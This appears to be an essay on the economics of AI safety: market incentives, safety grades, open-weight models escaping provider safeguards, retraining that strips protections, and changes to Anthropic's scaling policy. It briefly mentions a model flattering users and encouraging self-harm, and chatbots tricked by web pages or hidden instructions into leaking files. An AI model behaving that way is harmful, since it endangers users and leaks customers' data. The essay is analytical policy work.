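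The finding about India is less certain than it may appear. The reports do not prove that a drug caused the harm, and Noh and colleagues compared countries, which differ in much besides competition. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, rejected the study's premise, arguing that regulators from several countries inspect Indian factories, according to Deccan Herald. There is also direct evidence of good quality. Oakes (2020), in *Study*, reports that the FDA tested 252 products that are hard to manufacture, 217 of them generic, and all met US standards for containing the right dose and dissolving properly. Those tests would not detect every kind of contamination, so both results could be right.

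How factories are inspected seems to matter a good deal. In the United States, inspectors usually arrive without warning, while foreign factories have often had weeks or months to prepare. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, describes a trial of surprise inspections in India. The odds that a factory received the worst rating were about three and a half times as high as when the same factories had been warned. An AI developer that knows when outside testers will examine its model, and roughly what they will ask, has a similar chance to prepare.

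In November 2026, the FDA announced it would buy more drugs from pharmacies and wholesalers, test them and post the results on its website. Roy notes that the agency did not say how many it would test or what would happen to companies with poor results. If the results name the manufacturer, hospitals will for the first time have a regular official source of quality data for choosing between approved generic versions of the same drug.

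### Shipping software first and fixing it later

Software is closer to AI than drugs are, and buyers also have trouble judging its security. A program with a serious security flaw can work normally until someone exploits the flaw. The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that weak security made business sense.

Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, people prefer programs that others already use, and switching programs is inconvenient. The first company to gather many users may therefore keep most of the market for years. A company that spends an extra six months on security may lose those customers to a faster rival. Anderson concluded that it was rational to release a flawed product quickly and fix it by the third version.

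Security also makes a new operating system harder to write programs for, and its owner needs those programs to attract users. The owner therefore profits by leaving security out at first and adding it once users are unlikely to leave. Customers have no good way to tell whether a company's security claims are true, so they can't reliably reward one that takes more care. Anderson expected bad products to drive out good ones as a result, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

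Anderson also recalled the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software that protects them from viruses, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon. This is the same division as between buyer-facing and third-party safety, and it appeared in an industry that had already been selling security for years.

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Tyler Moore put more weight on who pays when security fails. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because they had less reason to spend the money well. A company's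 security budget is therefore a poor guide to how safe its products are, and the same caution applies to an AI developer's safety budget.

Microsoft seems at first to contradict Anderson. In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its software, and the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In his January 2002 memo *Trustworthy Computing*, Bill Gates told employees to put security before new features. Microsoft then halted most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 developers took security training and searched their code for flaws. The usual estimate of the cost is $100 million, about a third of 1 percent of that year's revenue. By its own count, Microsoft issued fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for its next server system as for the previous one over a comparable period.

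Over 90 percent of personal computers ran Windows, so Microsoft could delay a release without losing many customers, and it could easily afford the training. That supports the argument that thin margins and impatient customers make safety hard to pay for. But Microsoft had been just as dominant in the late 1990s, when it put features first. Market power let it afford the change, and two public disasters gave it a reason to make it. Its web server, one of the products that had embarrassed it most, also faced strong competition.

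Competition can improve security once a flaw is known. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Chris Forman and colleagues, studied flaws that affected several companies' products, often because the companies had used the same code. It found that a company released its fix sooner when more of its direct rivals had the same flaw. A company also moved faster when the flaw affected companies in other markets, which could not take its customers but might publish a fix first and so alert attackers to the weakness. A related 2010 study by Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues found that public disclosure of a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

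Anderson and Arora reach different conclusions because they studied different stages of a product's life. Before release, customers can see a product's release date and features but not how secure it is, so competition rewards speed. Once someone has published a flaw, customers can see which companies have fixed it, so competition pushes companies to release a fix, which also protects the customers waiting for it.

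AI developers probably respond to competition in both ways. If a researcher shows that a web page can trick North's model into sending out the travel agency's files, North has a strong reason to fix this before South does, because the agency will learn of the flaw and is the one at risk. Competition gives North much less reason to spend two months before release looking for undiscovered flaws, or to hurry a fix for a flaw that endangers only people who aren't its customers.

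### Restaurant grades and the outbreak that came first

If the problem is that buyers cannot see quality, publishing a score should help. Woodcock and Wosinska proposed scoring drug factories for this reason, and Gaffney (2013), in *Woodcock Proposes Manufacturing 'Scorecard' to Promote Consumer Awareness of Quality*, compared the scores to the letter grades that some cities require restaurants to display.

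The best-known restaurant grades come from Los Angeles County. In January 1998, after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county began giving each restaurant a grade card to post by its entrance. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants, but few diners saw the results.

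Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared. Customers seemed to respond too, since revenue rose by about 6 percent at restaurants with an A, barely changed at those with a B and fell slightly at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. For years, this was among the most cited evidence that disclosure makes products safer.

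Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader checked the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and a separate set of illnesses that doctors must report by law. With better data and methods, the 20 percent reduction did not hold up. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state shortly before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high beforehand and would have fallen relative to northern California even without the grades. They also found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

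Ho and colleagues examined illness, so their work does not overturn the finding that customers spent more at restaurants with an A. There is evidence that a clear grade can influence buyers, but no good evidence that it made them safer. Higher inspection scores do not prove that it did, because inspectors may become more generous once a restaurant can lose its A over a single point. Restaurants may also learn to pass inspections without keeping their kitchens much cleaner on other days.

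Drug buyers may respond to grades too. Ball reports an experiment in which thousands of consumers and pharmacists compared drugs whose labels showed the country of manufacture and a quality rating. They preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star one from the United States or Canada. Without ratings, they strongly favored American drugs over Indian and Chinese ones. People evidently use country as a stand-in for quality when they lack better information. But this was an experiment, and in practice the buyer is often a hospital's purchasing group with a budget to meet.

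### Public AI safety scores

Several organizations now publish scores that could do for AI what the cards did for restaurants. MLCommons, a consortium that includes AI companies, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which grades models on how often they give harmful answers. Stanford researchers score developers on how much they disclose. The broadest of these scores is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

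Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July 2026, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The table shows the results on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points. Existential safety means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a similarly large catastrophe.

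| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

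The institute has an advantage over a developer that grades itself, because it does not sell AI. Its experts also look at the safety of third parties, which customers have little reason to investigate. But they have to rely heavily on what companies publish or tell them. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade either by improving its precautions or by describing them better. Openness is valuable because outsiders need it to check anything else, but an open company can still pose a high risk of harm, just as a drug company with neat records can still sell a contaminated vial.

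The overall grade also combines things that different people care about. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is close to the average of its grades in the six areas, so good marks for transparency offset a D+ in existential safety. Europe's car ratings prevent this by setting separate minimums. According to Krishan, the experts who ranked Anthropic first also criticized it for "questionable military engagements". A customer who chose Claude because Anthropic had refused some of the Pentagon's terms would learn little about that issue from an overall grade of C+.

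A more basic limitation for a business choosing a model is that the index's scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions. The travel agency wants to know whether its chatbot will invent refunds or leak passport numbers, and two models from the same company may differ on both. If the agency runs an open-weight model through a hosting company, the developer's grade doesn't cover how the host protects the agency's data. A restaurant's card, by contrast, applies to the kitchen that will cook the customer's dinner. AILuminate is closer to this because it tests individual models, and it keeps some of its questions secret so that developers can't train for them. But it measures how a model responds to harmful requests, which is only part of what the agency needs to know.

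There is no good evidence that buyers use any of these scores. Anthropic came first in the index and gained business customers quickly, but its models' coding ability could explain much of that growth. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face, despite Z.ai's poor grade.

Publishing the grades hasn't kept developers from lowering their standards either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments. Four companies' grades had fallen since the previous edition, and only Meta's had risen. Grades might have fallen further without the index.

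The index makes it possible to test whether buyers care. Between the two editions, xAI dropped from a D to an F while Alibaba's grade stayed the same. If business customers used the grades, xAI should have lost more of them after July than similar companies did, especially in banking and healthcare, where buyers investigate their suppliers most carefully. Researchers would have to separate this from the effects of new models and prices, and one company's fall would not settle the question. Grade changes over several editions might, if researchers could compare them with customers' contracts or spending records.

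## Whether locally run models defeat provider safeguards

Even if customers chose developers by their safety grades, a criminal could still download a capable open-weight model and run it without a developer monitoring its use. How much protection outsiders lose depends on how many people do this and how capable their models are.

### What survives a download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of an open-weight model can switch off any filter supplied with it, and that nobody can monitor or recall all the copies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

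| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | The user can leave them out |
| Account checks | The developer can turn a customer away | Anyone can download the model |
| Usage monitoring | The developer can look for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal or correction | The developer can replace the model for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
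| Training to refuse harmful requests | Works alongside the filters | Stays in the model, but users can often remove it |
| Training data without dangerous material | Limits what the model knows | Stays in the model and is harder to undo |

Some leading open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested recent ones for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, safeguards hardly hindered it. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

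### How much harm moves elsewhere

Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse North's hosted model, and North's safeguards stop 90. Let *s* be the share of those 90 that people then take to a local model. Let *q* be how often the local model succeeds, relative to North's model without safeguards. Compared with having no safeguards at all, harm falls by

90 × (1 − *sq*) percent.

If *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, 45 attempts move and do as much harm as 27 would have done on North's model. Adding the 10 that get past North's safeguards makes 37, so harm falls by 63 percent. If *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, 81 attempts move and do as much harm as 77 would have done, so harm falls by only 13 percent. In both cases, North can truthfully tell the public that it blocks 90 percent of misuse.

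In the second case, North would gain little by improving its filter. Stopping 99 attempts instead of 90 would reduce harm by 14 percent instead of 13. Halving *q* would reduce harm by about 52 percent. Once most people who want to misuse AI have a good alternative, making open-weight models safer reduces harm far more than tightening the filter on a hosted one.

The calculation covers only deliberate misuse. Safeguards against accidents work as well as they did before.

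### How capable local models are

The best evidence on *q* concerns hacking. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organizations use different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has grown since July.

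AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the long attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI warned that the result might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April and open-weight models had yet to match them. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

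Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer in August, but only at some kinds of work. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's comparison of the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The ratio of their scores is a rough stand-in for *q*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | Approximate *q* | Fall in harm if *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 1 | 9% |
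| Building attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% | 0.7 | 33% |
| Attacks built in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 | 0.53 | 47% |

North's safeguards therefore still protect the public from the hardest attacks, even if nine in ten blocked attempts move elsewhere. They add little against attacks that an older model can carry out, and some of those are serious. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

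Scores per attempt may also understate *q*, because attackers can try again. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. For the same money, an attacker could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2. A model that succeeds half as often per attempt could therefore succeed more often per dollar, if failed attempts don't alert the victim.

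A gap of about six months gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose North's new model can carry out a kind of attack six months before any open-weight model can, and that after those six months *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95. North's safeguards reduce harm from that attack by 90 percent in the first half of the year and 13 percent in the second, or by about half over the whole year. How much this helps depends on what defenders do in the first six months. If software companies use the new model to find and fix their own flaws, the attack may no longer work by the time open-weight models can carry it out.

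Hardware slows some users down further. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Digital Applied (2026). At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end home graphics card has a few dozen. Most people would have to rent the machines or pay a hosting company. Smaller models eventually catch up, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on such a card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. That finding concerned general ability, so the delay for hacking could be different.

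### Which models criminals use

Nobody has measured *s*. The available reports, mostly from companies that sell security services or AI, describe what criminals discuss and offer for sale but don't count attacks.

In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Its operators would have had less reason to do this if a local model had worked equally well, which suggests that *s* was then well below 1. But each bypass was also a failure of a hosted safeguard. Such attempts belong with the 10 that got past North, and if there are many of them, real safeguards stop fewer than 90.

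Rapid7, a security company, found that some criminal services in early 2026 resold access to commercial models, while others used modified open-weight ones. ReliaQuest found the same mixture on criminals' online forums. Flashpoint describes criminals moving during the first half of the year toward running modified models on their own machines, so that they no longer have to buy access. One reason to expect this to continue is that open-weight models are approaching the hacking ability of the models that companies monitor, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

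Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* reports that ThreatDown researchers counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers had labeled "uncensored" or something similar. That figure measures uploads rather than use, and people also want such models for fiction or legitimate security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentioned in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can run on a hosted model, so the attackers may not have run the model themselves.

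People who make synthetic images of child sexual abuse have largely moved to local models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for this. For hacking, *s* seems to be rising, but the evidence does not show whether it is nearer 0.5 or 0.9. *s* probably also differs between people, since a group with its own engineers can easily move to a local model, while someone acting on impulse may give up after a refusal.

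### Protections that stay in the model

If developers could build open-weight models that stayed safe, *q* would fall for everyone who downloaded them. The obvious approach, training a model as usual and then removing its dangerous abilities before release, has not worked well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested several methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods removed an ability durably while leaving related skills intact.

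Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They first searched every document for technical terms from a list, which cleared about 92 percent of the documents. In their stricter version, they discarded the rest. In another version, when filtering data for the final stage of training, they used a small AI classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged and kept them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

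O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the targeted biology, scoring no better than chance on one type of test, but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models still resisted this training and were more than ten times as durable as models protected after training.

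This is the best evidence that a safeguard can keep working after a model is downloaded, but O'Brien and colleagues set out several limits. Their models were small and far from the best of their size, and multiple-choice questions about biology are only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. A second kind of protection reduced this problem, but no combination of protections they tested withstood every combination of attacks. Running 10,000 training steps is also not much of an obstacle for someone who can already run 100. Good training material may be harder to find, since the harmless research dataset and tests used in such experiments cost more than $200,000 to make.

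Newer work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases about it from the training data, rather than whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with results comparable to using about 1/30 of the computing power. Models filtered word by word scored close to chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

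Filtering also takes knowledge away from customers with good reasons to want it, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by training a model with removable parts. Training on virology material, for example, mainly changes one small part of the network, which the developer can delete before releasing the weights. The developer could still offer the full model to approved customers. One training run produced roughly the same results as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the compute.

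Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. They do not know whether the method works at the size of today's leading models, or whether it still works after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The method also depends on labeled training data. When half the data was unlabeled, a model with the relevant parts removed still predicted text in the forbidden fields as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. Filtering did worse, producing a model that predicted this text as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through training.

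None of these methods has solved the problem of hacking, where the evidence of misuse is strongest. Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can easily separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending a computer. A model trained without knowledge of attacks might have been useless to Hugging Face when the company investigated its break-in. Casper and colleagues also note that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss, so its success depends on how it is done.

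A developer can also decide not to release a model at all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, retrained it to test how dangerous it could be made. The retrained version was still less capable in biology and hacking than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. This result helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. Such a test is most informative about attacks that exist on the day of release, but the weights stay available permanently. Bengio and colleagues consider the real-world effectiveness of all these protections a key gap in the evidence.

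Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Axios, it first gave the model only to selected security partners, who worked in controlled environments. That gave defenders a head start, but by November an engineer could rent the model from a European host.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against such models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies accused of improper distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one.

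American technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open-weight models lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. The signatories admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified copies can be hard to trace. But they saw closed models as risky too, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. They also argued that defenders need comparable models if attackers have advanced AI, and that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

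Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

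He disagreed with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while developing a defense would take years. He wanted tests to settle the question.

Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, as saying that the company would not stop until it had crippled open source. The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with Anthropic's commercial strategy. Anthropic also had a specific grievance, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had objected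 that other companies' models offered the same capability. That objection resembles the argument against restricting open weights.

As The Next Web points out, Anthropic's positions are compatible. In June it wanted to keep selling a model that it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing one. Its critics also had money at stake, since the signatories include chipmakers, companies that host open-weight models, and downstream firms that want cheaper suppliers. Having a financial interest doesn't make either side's argument wrong.

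The two sides agree more about bans than about what a test should measure. The *Singapore Consensus* says a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what people could do with it after retraining it for harm. A hosted model can be judged with its safeguards in place. If North and South build equally capable models but only South wants to publish its weights, North's model might pass and South's might fail under the same rule. Amodei could defend that result as reflecting a real difference in risk, while South could fairly call it a ban on the strongest open-weight models.

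The answer may differ by field. The signatories' case is strongest in hacking, because software companies can often fix a flaw within days, although the Firefox attacks show that even a short delay can be dangerous. Amodei's case is strongest in biology, where a defense takes much longer. Filtering has also worked best in biology, so requiring developers to remove the most dangerous biology before release might give up few of the benefits the signatories want.

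### Whether restricting American developers would help

A rule that binds only American companies would leave foreign models available. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. Stoica argues that once such models are freely available, limiting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

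Restrictions on American companies would therefore change *s* and *q* in the calculation very little. Hall cites a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. If American open-weight models disappeared, a criminal could use one of those. In June, Uren made a similar argument about restricting Anthropic's strongest model (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026).

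Stoica's objection is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have. Restrictions could still delay the spread of new ones. An article in Just Security grants this, though it argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The length of the delay may depend partly on American companies. Amodei argues that distillation brings Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. If he is right, a company that limits who can use its newest model and prevents large-scale copying of its answers also slows the development of the models that would replace it.

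Mandatory testing faces the same objection unless China takes part, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has its own interest in preventing them.

### What paying customers still get

Bypassing North's safeguards reduces their benefit to the public without necessarily reducing their value to the travel agency. The 3-cent safeguard saves the customer 1 cent and prevents 10 cents of harm to outsiders. Suppose all of that harm comes from deliberate misuse. If *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, outsiders gain 7 cents instead of 10, and the total benefit of 8 cents is still well above the safeguard's cost. If *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, outsiders gain only about 1.5 cents. The total benefit, including the customer's unchanged saving of 1 cent, is then about 2.5 cents, which is less than the safeguard costs.

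Liability could lead North to keep the safeguard anyway. A court might hold North responsible for attacks carried out with its own model but not with someone else's. North would then avoid the full 10 cents of liability by driving attackers away, even if most of them succeed elsewhere. Fear of bad publicity gives North the same incentive. A developer can therefore have good commercial reasons to keep a safeguard that no longer protects the public much.

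Protection against leaks and hidden instructions remains valuable to the agency, and may become more so, because criminals with good local models can attack its chatbot more often. But open-weight models also compete with North on buyer-facing safety. AISI says one benefit of these models is that customers can keep all their data on their own systems, and another is that no provider can change or discontinue the model. An agency that cares mostly about privacy might prefer to run its own model. It would then have to provide the filters, security and monitoring that North includes in the price, which a bank can do more easily than a small travel agency.

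### Hosting companies and downstream firms

The largest open-weight models need expensive machines, so many of their users depend on a hosting company, which can apply most of the safeguards that a developer can. ThreatDown found that several criminal AI services relied on commercial cloud companies, which may not have known what they were hosting.

Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, so that 81 of North's blocked attempts move to open-weight models. If 70 percent of these use commercial hosts, and the hosts stop half of those for good, total harm falls by 40 percent instead of 13. The hosts would reduce harm more than North could by perfecting its own filter.

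Companies that host open-weight models have little commercial reason to monitor their customers. Many hosts sell the same models, so a customer turned away by one can try another. Monitoring also costs money and may put off businesses that chose an open-weight model for its privacy. Account checks would therefore probably have to be required of all hosts, and even then they would miss people who run models on their own machines and hosts in countries that did not take part.

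Downstream firms can limit the damage an AI system does, whichever model they use. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. The travel agency could let its chatbot look up bookings but require an employee to approve refunds. If the chatbot followed a hidden instruction, it could not send anyone money by itself. The agency has its own reasons to pay for such limits, which also protect its travelers. But someone who builds an agent to attack strangers will leave these limits out.

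## What AI companies did when safety commitments became costly

The three views also predict different behavior from developers. If competition makes safety unaffordable, developers should drop expensive safeguards. If buyers reward safety, developers should copy each other's safeguards. If buyers pay only for their own protection, developers should keep the safeguards that protect customers and weaken the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done things that fit more than one prediction.

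### The race to the top

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises, such as adding stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its own staff would develop safeguards faster if the company could not launch a model without them (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies, which might grow into industry standards or laws. Anthropic calls this second hope a "race to the top".

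Within a few months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. Some companies later added filters for requests about biological weapons, like those Anthropic turned on in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union began to require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the companies' policies as a foundation for these laws.

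But rivals can copy a safety policy even if they haven't lost any customers over safety. Governments were also asking for such policies, and Anthropic itself links its policy to commitments that companies made at an international summit in Seoul. Publishing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, because a working filter for biology requests can annoy paying customers every day.

The new laws also allowed developers to weaken their voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) similarly separated its legal compliance from its voluntary policy in May. Each company can therefore change its voluntary policy as long as it still meets the legal requirements.

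### Anthropic's promise to pause

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. According to Anthropic, this requirement applied regardless of what other developers did.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans and recommendations are similar for existing dangers. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the protections that keep its models from helping people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons. The plans and recommendations differ more for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI protect their models even against the most capable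 governments, but it promises to research better security, monitor its own AI development more closely, and publish reports.

Anthropic also replaced some firm requirements with public goals that it will grade itself on. It promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, admits that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". That is more cautious than the argument by Anthropic's president that the market will reward safe AI.

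Some promises to delay "highly capable" models remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic defines such models as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Effect of having close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | The promise rarely applies |
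| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary | One careless competitor cancels the promise |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | More competitors to learn from |

Interchangeable models therefore weaken the promises that could stop a release, but not the promise to copy cheap safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but has not committed to doing so. Whether it would pause is no longer a remote question, because in November it told investors, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

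### Whether a pause by one company helps

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if careful companies paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and their more careful rivals could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

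Suppose two AI companies, North and South, each create a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe. If North pauses, its 1 percent disappears, so the world is worse off only if South's yearly chance rises above 2 percent. That could happen if South takes over North's customers and uses the money to train riskier models, or if South had been relying on North's safety research. If South's risk rises only to 1.5 percent, North's pause still helps, but half as much as it would have if South's risk had stayed the same.

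The argument shows that a pause by one company may achieve little, but it doesn't show that the pause would do harm. North's filter may also achieve little when attackers can use a local model instead.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic gave three reasons for acting when it did. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it might need later were more than any one company could put in place alone. The research organization RAND, for example, considers the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

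The company was blunter about competition when speaking to the press. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Falling prices and thin margins do not appear in any of these explanations. Anthropic said it had implemented its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, and its revenue was growing by billions of dollars a month. Training is expensive, so that growth does not show the company was profitable, but it still seemed able to afford its safety staff. A race for capability explains the change better than price pressure does.

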